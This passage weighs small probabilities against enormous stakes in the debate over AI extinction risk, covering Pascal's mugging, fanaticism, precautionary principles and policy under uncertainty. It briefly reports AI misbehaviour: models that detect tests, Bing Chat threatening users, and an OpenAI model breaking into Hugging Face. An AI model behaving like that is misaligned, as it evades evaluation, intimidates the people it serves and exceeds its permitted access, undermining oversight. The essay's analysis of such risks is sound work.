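The 0.1% has to mean 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. If mathematicians removed a thousandth of a 10% risk, the same calculation would give 820,000 lives. Gowers also supposes the 0.1% reduction and doesn't claim that anyone has shown it is achievable. Jacob Tsimerman, the mathematician who founded the institute Gowers advises, expects a treaty to slow AI down to do far more, at least in the short term.

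Many people would distrust the calculation even if the 0.1% were right, because very high stakes can make almost any probability look important. Reducing the risk by one in a million would save 8,200 lives in expectation. Reducing it by one in a billion would save 8, even though the work would almost certainly make no difference to anyone.

### Pascal's mugging

The standard example of this problem is *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get it. The arrows are a short way to write enormous numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers of three, 7.6 trillion levels high. The fourth arrow makes the number far larger still.

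The threat is almost certainly a lie, but it's hard to justify a probability small enough to offset such a large number of victims. One common rule assigns lower probabilities to claims whose shortest full descriptions are longer. This doesn't help much here, because four arrows and two digits are enough to describe the number of victims. The stranger can multiply the stakes enormously while making his story only slightly longer. Yudkowsky wouldn't pay, but he admitted that he couldn't satisfactorily explain why.

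Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, replaces the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him. In return, the mugger offers to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion, so his expected gain in days is:

(1 / 10 quadrillion) × 1,000 quadrillion − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99

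Pascal hands over the wallet because he values every extra day of life equally and does not discount future days. The mugger can persuade him without promising an infinite reward.

One reply is that the mugger is just as likely to do the opposite of what he says, so the two possibilities cancel out. This worked for the pencil that might destroy the world. But people keep their word somewhat more often than they do the exact opposite, and with numbers this large, even a very slight difference in probability matters.

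A more promising reply is that the mugger becomes less believable as he offers more. Pascal makes this point himself in Bostrom's dialogue, while he and the mugger are still discussing money. He gives the mugger a one-in-1,000 chance of returning with 100 livres, but a much lower chance of returning with 20,000. If the probability always falls at least as fast as the offer grows, the mugger gains nothing by offering more. But it is hard to explain why the probability should always fall that fast.

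Gowers's sum resists Pascal's mugging in one respect, because it counts only people alive today. At most 8.2 billion lives can be lost, so a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of extinction means an expected loss of less than a millionth of a life. The problem returns if future generations count too. If 10 quadrillion people might live in the future, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion would be worth 10 million lives. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* uses this reasoning in a mugging where a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and appeals to the tiny chance that everyday actions affect humanity's long-term future.

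### The devil's 50,000 offers

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that refusing to let tiny probabilities decide what we do is harder than it sounds. In their story, you are about to die, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but has a 0.1% chance of not working. You accept, and he makes another offer on the same terms, and then another.

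| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Every trade looks good, since it multiplies the reward by ten and barely changes the odds. But someone who accepts all 50,000 has swapped a certain year of life for almost certain death that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such gambles must have at least one of three faults:

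- It is reckless, which means that it recommends giving up any sure benefit, however good, for a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous one.
- It is timid, which means that it sometimes allows people to refuse an arbitrarily large increase in the reward to avoid a tiny decrease in its probability.
- It is non-transitive, which means that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

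The proof is that if a theory isn't timid, then for every ticket there is a better one with a larger reward and a slightly lower chance of winning it. Enough of these swaps lead from a guaranteed reward to a tiny chance of a vast one. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

People who give up transitivity can prefer each ticket to the one before without preferring the last to the first. But someone whose preferences run in a circle might pay a little for each swap in a series and end up with the ticket she started with.

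A timid theory usually limits how good an outcome can be. Suppose 10 billion happy years is very close to that limit, and compare two bets on a fair coin. One gives 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Someone who follows the theory may choose the first bet to avoid the extra second of misery, even though neither bet involves a small probability.

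Extinction is a loss, and Beckstead and Thomas think timidity about losses is even less plausible than timidity about gains. At some point, someone timid about losses would rather face a 10% chance of an unimaginably large disaster than a 10.1% chance of a much smaller one.

Recklessness has its own problems, and the St Petersburg gamble is the best-known example. It gives a 1/2 chance of a prize worth 2, a 1/4 chance of one worth 4, a 1/8 chance of one worth 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. A reckless person would therefore give back any prize she won, however large, to play again. She would also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward, so she might spend her whole life trying to reach heaven because of stories she thinks are almost certainly false.

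### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Some philosophers accept that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can outweigh a smaller benefit that is certain, a view they call fanaticism. Harris's *Summary* of one such argument describes a person with £1,500 to donate. She could buy mosquito nets, which would probably save one life. She could also fund a project to simulate human brains on computers, which is probably physically impossible but might allow valuable lives to continue almost for ever. The simulation project has the higher expected value if its possible benefit is large enough.

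*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that fanaticism is easier to accept than the alternatives. People who reject it have to turn down attractive trades like the one the devil offers. They must also either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability change their minds.

Their choices can also depend on distant events they cannot affect. If there is a limit to how good the world can be, how much a new life adds depends on how many good lives there have already been. A donor choosing between mosquito nets and the long shot would then need to know how well people lived in ancient Egypt. On some of these views, she could prefer the nets today while knowing that she would prefer the long shot whatever she learned about Egypt.

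Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, also finds that rejecting fanaticism completely requires giving up one of three very plausible principles, including that preferences shouldn't run in a circle and that any outcome could be better or worse. But he adds that arguing *for* even a weak form of fanaticism requires more controversial assumptions.

These arguments make it hard to dismiss Gowers's sum just because the probability in it is small, but they help much less in deciding whether to trust that probability. In the stories about devils and coins, the odds are given, so someone offered one chance in 10^21 knows that it isn't one in 10^30. When people estimate the chance of a real event that unlikely, nobody can rule out being wrong by that much.

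### Ignoring very small probabilities

The simplest way to stop the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, which Monton (2019) proposes in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. He points out that anyone who always follows expected value could, with high probability, end up "poor and on death's door". Most people probably already ignore some very small probabilities, such as the chance of being hit by a meteorite, when they plan their day.

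A rule for ignoring small probabilities is hard to state exactly. Suppose people ignore any probability below one in a million. A 1% chance of extinction over the next 30 years is well above that, but spread evenly it comes to about one in 1.1 million per day. Someone who considers each day separately would ignore the risk on every day, and so ignore the whole 1%. Almost any event can be divided into versions that are each improbable enough to ignore.

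*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) lists other objections. People who ignore outcomes below a probability threshold don't care whether an outcome's probability is just below the threshold or a million times lower, or whether the outcome would kill one person or everyone. They would also refuse any bet on such an outcome, even at excellent odds.

Beckstead and Thomas try to repair the rule by having people ignore the extreme ends of the whole range of outcomes, for example the best and worst 0.001%, except to break ties, rather than ignore individual outcomes. Dividing an event into smaller pieces then makes no difference. But a 0.0011% chance of a vast reward still outweighs any certain benefit, while a 0.0009% chance counts for almost nothing. It's hard to believe that so small a difference matters so much. Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise version of the rule either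 still gives fanatical verdicts or leads to circular preferences.

Ignoring tiny probabilities is a reasonable habit, and may be enough for people with limited time, but it is a poor principle. A government that applied it to extinction risks would have to choose a threshold, a period and a way of grouping the causes, and it could choose them so that almost any risk fell below the threshold.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

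Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the mistake usually comes earlier, when people estimate the expected value. Some donors had told him that charities working to prevent extinction must be the best, because any imaginable chance of success would give them the highest expected value. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he replied that a rough estimate should count for less than a careful one.

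He illustrates this with a website that ranks beers. The site treats every beer as if it had ten extra reviews, each giving the average score of 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore gets (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13, or about 3.97. A beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 gets 4.70 and correctly ranks higher.

The same idea works for estimates of how much good a project will do. Suppose the true effects of similar projects follow a bell curve, or normal distribution, centred on zero. Most projects do little, some help and some do harm. This is the prior. Someone then estimates that a new project has an effect of x, and the error in the estimate also follows a bell curve. By Bayes' theorem, the best estimate after taking both into account is:

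adjusted estimate = x × (prior variance) / (prior variance + error variance)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread. Suppose projects of a certain cost save zero lives on average, with a standard deviation of one life, and an enthusiast says that a new one will save ten. If the standard deviation of the error is three lives, the adjusted estimate is 10 × 1 / (1 + 9), or one life. The answer depends heavily on how good the enthusiast's evidence is:

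| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 lives | 8 lives |
| 1 life | 5 lives |
| 3 lives | 1 life |
| 10 lives | 0.1 lives |

This matters even if the enthusiast is unbiased. Suppose a donor compares three projects that all do no good, using estimates that are right on average but have an error with a standard deviation of one life. The highest of the three estimates will average about 0.85 lives. If she always picks the project with the highest estimate, she will usually be disappointed. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives this as a reason to make adjustments like Karnofsky's.

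Karnofsky assumes that the error in the mugger's claim is as large as the claim itself. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1, a claim of X is then worth X / (X² + 1). A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so a larger promise gives less reason to pay the mugger.

This result relies on the bell curve, which makes extreme values almost impossible. Real projects don't seem to follow one. The campaign that eradicated smallpox did far more good than a bell curve fitted to ordinary health projects would allow. Suppose instead that 99% of projects follow the same prior as before, but 1% are exceptional and have a standard deviation of ten lives. This prior has a heavier tail, meaning that very large effects are rare but possible. With an error of three lives, the two priors give:

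| Enthusiast's estimate | Adjusted, bell-curve prior | Adjusted, heavier-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 lives | 1 life | 2.8 lives |
| 20 lives | 2 lives | 18 lives |

Under the bell curve, the estimate of 20 lives must be almost entirely error. Under the heavier-tailed prior, the project is far more likely to be exceptional, so the donor should take the estimate nearly at face value. The change helps the mugger much less. If he claims 10 with an error of 10, the heavier tail raises the value of his claim only from about 0.10 to 0.14, because his word is very weak evidence that he is exceptional.

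The adjustment applies most naturally to claims about what an action will achieve. Gowers's figure of eight million lives depends on a 0.1% reduction that nobody has measured. Someone who thinks research projects never have effects on that scale should discount the figure almost entirely, while someone who thinks a few people occasionally change the course of a new technology should discount it less. Karnofsky admits that it's hard to justify any particular prior and that he trusts his intuitions against such calculations more than he trusts his formula.

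### Is extinction by AI a Pascalian risk?

*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* criticizes the use of "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes. The term doesn't fit most warnings about AI. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is at least a quadrillion times the probability Pascal gave to the mugger keeping his promise. Even 1% is higher than a typical house's chance of catching fire in a given year, and people buy fire insurance without feeling tricked.

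If the probability of extinction really is 1% or 10%, none of the puzzles about devils and muggers gives a reason to ignore it. People who think these figures are absurd are disputing the estimates, not whether we should act on probabilities of that size, so they need to say what is wrong with the estimates. They may well be able to, because the evidence behind expert forecasts is weak.

Small probabilities also arise when the risk itself is large, because any one person may be able to do little about it. Suppose 10,000 researchers each reduce the risk of extinction by one in 10 million. Each has a negligible chance of making a difference, and if they all ignored such chances, none of them would do the work. Together they reduce the risk by 0.1%, which corresponds to Gowers's figure of eight million lives. Voters in a large election are in a similar position. It therefore makes more sense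 to ask what the whole group can achieve and then whether adding one more member is worthwhile.

The Pascalian objection becomes much stronger if the probability of extinction is around one in a million. A risk that small still means 8,200 expected deaths. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, a government should be willing to spend about £16 billion to remove the risk. But nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance of extinction by AI from a one-in-a-billion chance, which would justify spending only about £16 million.

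Side effects also matter more when the risk is tiny. Slowing AI down might delay a vaccine that humanity turns out to need, or leave the technology to a more reckless country. A one-in-a-million chance that this leads to extinction would cancel the whole benefit of removing a one-in-a-million risk, but would hardly affect the case for removing a 10% risk. Side effects this unlikely could decide the matter at Thorstad's estimate of one in 5 million, but not at the levels in most of the forecasts by AI researchers.

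### How much risk would a planner accept?

Advanced AI could also make people much richer, so a government might accept some risk of extinction in return. Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate how much in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They imagine a planner who wants the best for humanity and must choose between two options. Without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year forever and AI poses no risk. With a takeover, everyone dies at once with probability p, and otherwise the AI serves people perfectly and consumption grows by 30% a year.

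The planner's choice depends on how much people benefit from extra wealth. Growiec and Prettner use a standard formula for the benefit, or utility, of consuming an amount C:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

The number θ measures risk aversion. The higher it is, the less an extra pound is worth to someone who is already rich. If θ is above 1, utility has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can exceed. If θ is 1 or less, there is no ceiling (at exactly 1, utility is the logarithm of C). The planner adds up utility over all future years, gives each year 3% less weight than the one before, and counts extinction as zero. The highest acceptable risk is then:

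p = 1 − (total utility without a takeover) / (total utility with a safe takeover)

With θ at 1.5, their preferred value, they get 0.28%. With θ at 2 they get about 0.001%, and with θ at 1, 45%. With θ at 0.7, total utility after a safe takeover is infinite, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. This is the recklessness Beckstead and Thomas described, and it arises here in a model that economists might otherwise consider quite ordinary.

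The 0.28% is so low because, under the planner's utility function, people have almost nothing left to gain. When θ is 1.5, total utility cannot exceed 66.67. It is already 66.43 without a takeover, and a safe takeover raises it only to 66.62.

This in turn depends on how rich people are at the start. Growiec and Prettner describe consumption as a multiple of the minimum that a person needs to survive, but their results imply a starting level of about 47,000. That would be reasonable as a yearly amount in dollars. As a multiple of the minimum, it means that people could survive on a 47,000th of what they now consume. If the starting level is 100 times the minimum instead, the same formulas give very different answers:

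| Risk aversion (θ) | Highest acceptable risk, as published | Starting at 100 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything below 100% | anything below 100% |
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

The 3% annual discount rate also has a large effect. With θ at 1.5, the planner would accept a takeover that was certain to kill everyone, as long as it happened at least 196 years later, because everything after that date gets only about 0.28% of the total weight. People who care about humanity's long-term future would reject this. Those who expect AI to cure diseases might object that the model leaves out longer lives.

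Growiec and Prettner compare their 0.28% limit with published p(doom) figures and conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is slightly above this limit, even before allowing for the chance that no takeover happens, but far below the 6.2% limit given by a more realistic starting level. If θ is 1.5, Hubinger's figure of more than 10% exceeds both limits, but a planner with θ at 1 could accept it. Two people who agree on the probability of extinction can therefore disagree about whether to take the risk. Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders and company heads will make the decision for everyone, and suspect that such people are unusually willing to take risks.

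## Does a near deadline justify acting on weaker evidence?

Growiec and Prettner's planner has to choose at once. A real government can also wait for better evidence, but the danger may arrive first. People who think AI will surpass humans within a few years often cite the short time left as a reason to act on evidence that would normally be too weak. Whether they are right depends on how believing a claim differs from acting on it.

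### How the cost of a mistake sets the standard

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid value judgements. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so someone has to decide when it is strong enough, and in Rudner's view this "will depend on how serious a mistake would be". In his example, we should want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

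Rudner also asked how confident the Manhattan Project's scientists needed to be that the first bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Nobody seems to know, since the 1946 report on igniting the atmosphere gave no probability.

Philosophers call the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one inductive risk, a term that Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*, traces to Carl Hempel. A simple formula shows how it affects a decision. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missing a real danger. Acting is better when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means:

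p > F / (F + M)

If destroying a good batch of the drug costs £10,000 and selling a poisonous one does £10 million of harm, the company should destroy any batch with more than about a 0.1% chance of being poisonous. It would be right to destroy a batch even if it were 99% sure the batch was safe. High stakes lower the probability at which a precaution is worthwhile, but they aren't evidence that the danger is more likely.

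The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let others decide what to do. The same result may be good enough for one purpose but not another, so no single threshold would suit everyone who uses it.

Values can affect the probability itself, which is a problem for Jeffrey's otherwise attractive division of labour. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive risk and values in science*, argues that scientists have to consider the consequences of error during their research. Her example is studies of the pollutant dioxin, in which pathologists examined slides of liver tissue from the same rats and disagreed about how many had tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours makes regulators more likely to restrict a harmless dose, while leaving them out makes regulators more likely to allow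 a harmful one. Any probability later calculated from the counts depends on how the doubtful slides were classified.

People who test AI models face similar choices, such as whether to call a false answer a deception or a mistake. They can't avoid these judgements, but they can explain how they made them. Jeffrey's advice is still useful for the final probability, because the stakes count twice if a forecaster raises her p(doom) on the grounds that extinction would be terrible and a government then multiplies it by the number of lives at risk.

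Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz went further in 1993, arguing that ordinary scientific practice isn't enough when "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". In their alternative, which they called post-normal science, specialists would no longer check each other's work alone but as part of an "extended peer community" that includes people the decision will affect. Extinction by AI fits their description well, and it would affect everyone. Outsiders could question assumptions that AI researchers share, and they have as much right as researchers to say which risks are acceptable. But they can't supply the missing facts, and consulting them takes time, which is scarce when a decision is urgent.

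### Acting now or waiting for a test

Suppose a government thinks a danger is real with probability p. A precaution costs C and, if the danger is real, prevents a loss of B. The government can take the precaution now or wait for a test that will show for certain whether the danger is real. But there is a probability q that the result will come too late for the precaution to help.

Acting now costs C. If the government waits and the result comes in time, it pays C only if the danger is real. If the result comes too late, it loses B if the danger is real. The expected cost of waiting is therefore:

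qpB + (1 − q)pC

Acting now is better when this is greater than C, or equivalently when:

qpB > C(1 − (1 − q)p)

With a 5% chance of danger and a loss 100 times the cost of the precaution, the government should act now if q is above about 19%. Suppose the test takes ten years. If the point of no return is equally likely to come at any time in the next 100 years, q is 10% and the government should wait. If it is equally likely to come at any time in the next 20 years, q is 50% and the government should act. A nearer deadline raises q but doesn't change p, the 5% chance of danger.

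The same formula gives the lowest probability of danger that justifies acting at once:

p > C / (qB + (1 − q)C)

| Chance that the result comes too late (q) | Probability needed if B is 100 times C | Probability needed if B is 1,000 times C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | certainty | certainty |
| 1% | 50% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 1% | 0.1% |

A near deadline can therefore justify acting on much weaker evidence, but only down to the level in the last row. When the result is sure to come too late, the government should compare the cost of the precaution with the expected loss, pB. The deadline removes the reason to wait, but it can't justify a precaution that costs more than the loss it would prevent on average.

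For a hard-to-test risk, the last row may apply even when the threat is distant. If nobody can find out whether superhuman AI would kill everyone until someone builds it, q is close to 100% whether that happens in five years or fifty. If it is fifty years away, there may still be good reasons to wait, because people might learn something useful or invent a cheaper precaution. But much of the case for acting on incomplete evidence comes from the lack of a decisive test, and people often mistakenly attribute it to the deadline.

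### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that a government can act as soon as it has the result. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments can move that fast. If a law takes three years to pass and come into force, a result that arrives two years before the point of no return is too late. The value of q has to account for such delays.

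The calculation also treats the precaution as permanent. Suppose the government can cancel it and recover 80% of the cost if the test comes in time and shows no danger. In the 5% example, acting now is better whenever q is above about 4.5%, compared with 19% before. Governments therefore need less evidence to justify a temporary precaution than a permanent one, provided that they actually lift it.

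Precautions can also be dangerous. If the precaution itself has a 1% chance of causing a loss as large as the one it prevents, the threshold for q in the same example doubles to about 39%. If that chance is 4% or more, acting now never does better than waiting.

When the threat is extinction, a precaution's side effects can matter more than its price. At £2 million per life, 8.2 billion lives are worth about £16 quadrillion, or 16,400 times the cost of a £1 trillion precaution. If q is 50%, a one-in-8,000 chance of danger is roughly enough to justify paying for it. But if the precaution itself has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing extinction in another way, the expected loss from that side effect is about £16 trillion, sixteen times the precaution's price.

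### Precautionary principles

Many officials have no probability they trust enough to use in such a formula, and precautionary principles are meant for them. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version doesn't require any particular action. Stronger versions require people who want to do something new to show first that it is safe.

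The philosopher Neil Manson (2002) found that these rules share a structure. Each says how bad the possible damage has to be, how much evidence must connect it to the activity, and what people should then do. He objected to versions that require only the possibility of a catastrophe. Applied to AI, such a rule would forbid building it, because AI could kill everyone. It would also forbid halting development, because without AI we might fail to stop a deadly pandemic, or enforcing a ban could start a nuclear war. Pascal's wager has the same problem, because one can also imagine a god who punishes believers.

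Sunstein makes a similar complaint about strong precautionary principles, but defends a narrower one for catastrophes whose probability nobody can reliably estimate, as long as officials count the costs and dangers of the precautions. He adds that it can be worth paying to avoid an irreversible step while people learn more, much as an investor pays for the option to buy later.

Stephen Gardiner (2006) set out conditions under which people should follow a rule called maximin, which tells them to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a rule for everyday life maximin is absurd, because anyone who followed it would never cross a road to meet a friend. Gardiner, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, limits it to cases where:

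- people have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- they care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

He also requires the outcomes to be realistic, which excludes the wilder catastrophes that Manson had in mind.

Critics of p(doom) figures help to establish the first condition for AI. If they are right that the forecasts have no sound basis, that favors maximin over calculating expected values. Extinction clearly satisfies the third condition, but the second is more doubtful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years. People who have such diseases now care a great deal about what they might gain from AI.

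It is also unclear which option is the cautious one. If stopping development in some countries would let an authoritarian government build AI first, stopping might have an unacceptable outcome too. The requirement that outcomes be realistic helps decide which of these fears to take seriously, but calling an outcome realistic already involves roughly judging its probability.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, apply the precautionary principle to AI because the possible harm is extreme and its likelihood unknown. They note that people have already applied it to research that makes viruses more dangerous and to proposals for cooling the planet artificially. As a precaution, they propose developing a different kind of AI that would explain the world and estimate probabilities but have no goals of its own. This would keep some of AI's benefits,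 so it suits people who don't meet Gardiner's second condition.

They also cite surveys in which many researchers gave more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and they call the likelihood "non-negligible". They need this claim about likelihood because without it they would have no answer to someone who imagines an equally terrible result of building their alternative. So their case depends partly on forecasts with well-known weaknesses.

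### Is a 1% chance enough?

One argument put forward online in 2026 tries to justify urgent action on the basis of a very small probability. Its premises are that nothing in principle prevents people from building superintelligent AI and that nobody can be sure this is more than a decade away. On this view, a reasonable person should therefore accept at least a 1% chance that within ten years we will have a technology we can't be confident of surviving. That would be a credible near-term risk, and such risks call for urgent investigation and investment in precautions.

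A critic replied that the chance for any particular decade should start far below 1%, and that today's AI lacks abilities a superintelligence would need, such as working out what it can't do and efficiently learning it. The critic added that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. But "there is at least a 1% chance" is a much weaker claim than "this will happen", so it needs less evidence. To reject it, the critic has to be more than 99% confident that it won't happen. Another participant suggested starting with a 25% chance over the next century, which averages 2.5% a decade, and then dividing by five to be cautious, which still leaves 0.5% a decade.

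More recent developments favour the 1% figure. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes AI as surpassing people "in domain after domain". He writes that AI can't yet build its own successors without human involvement, but may be able to soon. He runs an AI company and has reasons to talk up its products, but it would take a strong argument to be 99% sure that he and many other researchers are wrong about the next ten years.

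But the 1% is the chance of building something that *might* kill everyone, not the probability of extinction. If such a technology has a 5% chance of doing so, the probability of extinction is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. At £2 million per life, a £1 trillion precaution that removed all of this risk would still be well worth the money, but one that removed only a hundredth of it would be worth about £80 billion.

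The critic's better objection is therefore that the precautions would achieve little. In the critic's view, nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist, and governments don't know what to regulate short of banning AI research. If that were true, B would be close to zero and there would be little point in acting, however near the deadline. This seems too pessimistic, since researchers can already test present models and companies can protect them from theft. But the 1% argument supports only precautions that are likely to work, so its supporters need to say which ones they mean.

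### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice between acting early and waiting the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench policies that don't work or even do harm, but waiting may leave people exposed to the risks.

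Part of the delay in getting good evidence comes from the technology, since a model that can detect a test is harder to assess. Companies add to the delay because they often don't publish what they know went wrong during training, and they use models internally that are more capable than any outsiders can study. Few outsiders could repeat the training themselves, because the cost of training the most advanced models has grown about 3.5-fold a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027 at that rate. Governments can reduce this secrecy, so they have some control over how soon good evidence arrives.

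Some companies have already acted on incomplete evidence. In 2025 several released new models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, though nobody had shown that they would. The companies had decided in advance that certain test results would trigger stronger protection, and they applied it even when they were unsure whether a model had reached that point. The safeguards cost much less than withdrawing the models, so the companies didn't need strong evidence of danger. But as Bengio, Clare and colleagues note, the companies' safety rules, unlike those for aircraft and nuclear power, typically don't put a number on acceptable risk. Rudner's question about the Manhattan Project applies to them as well.

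*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that although weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner. Substantive regulation limits what companies may do, such as by banning a food ingredient, while process regulation governs how they do it, such as through rules about nutrition labels. The paper lists 15 measures that would produce more evidence, such as registering the most advanced models with a government, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

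This fits the wait-or-act calculation. In the 5% example, a government should pay C to act at once if there is a 30% chance that its answer will come too late. If it could reduce that chance to 10%, it should wait, at an expected cost of about 0.55C. Measures that achieve this reduction are therefore worth up to about 45% of the cost of the full precaution, and most paperwork costs far less than that. They help less if there is no decisive evidence to find.

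Casper and colleagues also think demanding strong evidence favours some risks over others. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed it but never published a report on the causes, so other researchers learned little. Past success can also mislead people. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before it broke apart on the tenth. By Laplace's rule, the chance of failure on that flight would have been 1 in 11, but the earlier successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

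Casper and colleagues' history of other industries is more polemical. They quote a doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it shouldn't act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and the physicist Fred Singer, who in 1990 called climate science "too uncertain to justify drastic action". They print these remarks next to a 2024 letter from members of Congress who opposed an AI bill in California, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to see the demand for scientific proof as "a formula for inaction and delay".

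This is a good reason to ask who benefits from a call for more research. It is weaker evidence about AI, because large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer by 1965 and nothing comparable links AI to human extinction. A company that would lose money from regulation can still be right that the evidence for regulation is poor.

Casper and colleagues consider two objections to their list. One is that companies may find the measures burdensome, though the largest have already promised to take some of them voluntarily. The other is that the measures might lead to stricter rules later. They reply that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues found that the United States had only one of the 15 measures fully in place, a national AI safety institute. California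 has since passed a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Who has to justify what?

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for AI as Normal Technology, argue that a democratic government owes its citizens an explanation when it limits their freedom, and that it shouldn't limit their freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it restricted the release of AI models that anyone can download, for example, the people and companies that lost the most could fairly ask why they should make this sacrifice for a speculative danger. A forecaster's estimate of a 10% risk, given without explanation, wouldn't be an adequate answer.

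Governments need better reasons for costly restrictions than a number somebody made up. But companies impose risks on other people too. A company that builds superhuman AI acts on the belief that this is safe enough, which is also controversial, and nobody can opt out of the risk of extinction. If a 10% estimate can't be justified to a sceptic, a 0.01% estimate is probably just as hard to justify to someone who is worried. When neither side can prove its case, whoever decides who bears the burden of proof also decides what happens.

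Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay asked whether the policies shouldn't also do some good if the risk is high. This is a fair addition, because a government could otherwise adopt cheap, popular measures that are useful if the risk is low but far too weak if it is high.

The blogger Scott Alexander calls a related mistake the "safe uncertainty fallacy": concluding that the future of AI will be fine because it is completely uncertain. A driver in thick fog has no reason to assume that the road ahead is clear, or that a lorry is blocking it. Slowing down is sensible either way, because it delays the driver only slightly and gives them more time to see.

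### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei announced that Anthropic would start the main training run for its next model in January 2027 instead of November 2026, a delay of at least six weeks. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from improving its models to projects such as alignment.

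OpenAI had acted on a different kind of evidence, an accident that had already happened. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was forced to pause training after its model broke into Hugging Face. Pausing after an accident is easier to justify to investors and customers than pausing before one. Waiting for an accident works for dangers that give a warning people can survive, but it offers no protection against a danger whose first clear sign is fatal.

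Anthropic's delay also needed less evidence because it was short and easy to end. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks this estimate is slightly low. Whether the delay reduces the risk therefore depends mostly on what Anthropic does with the six weeks.

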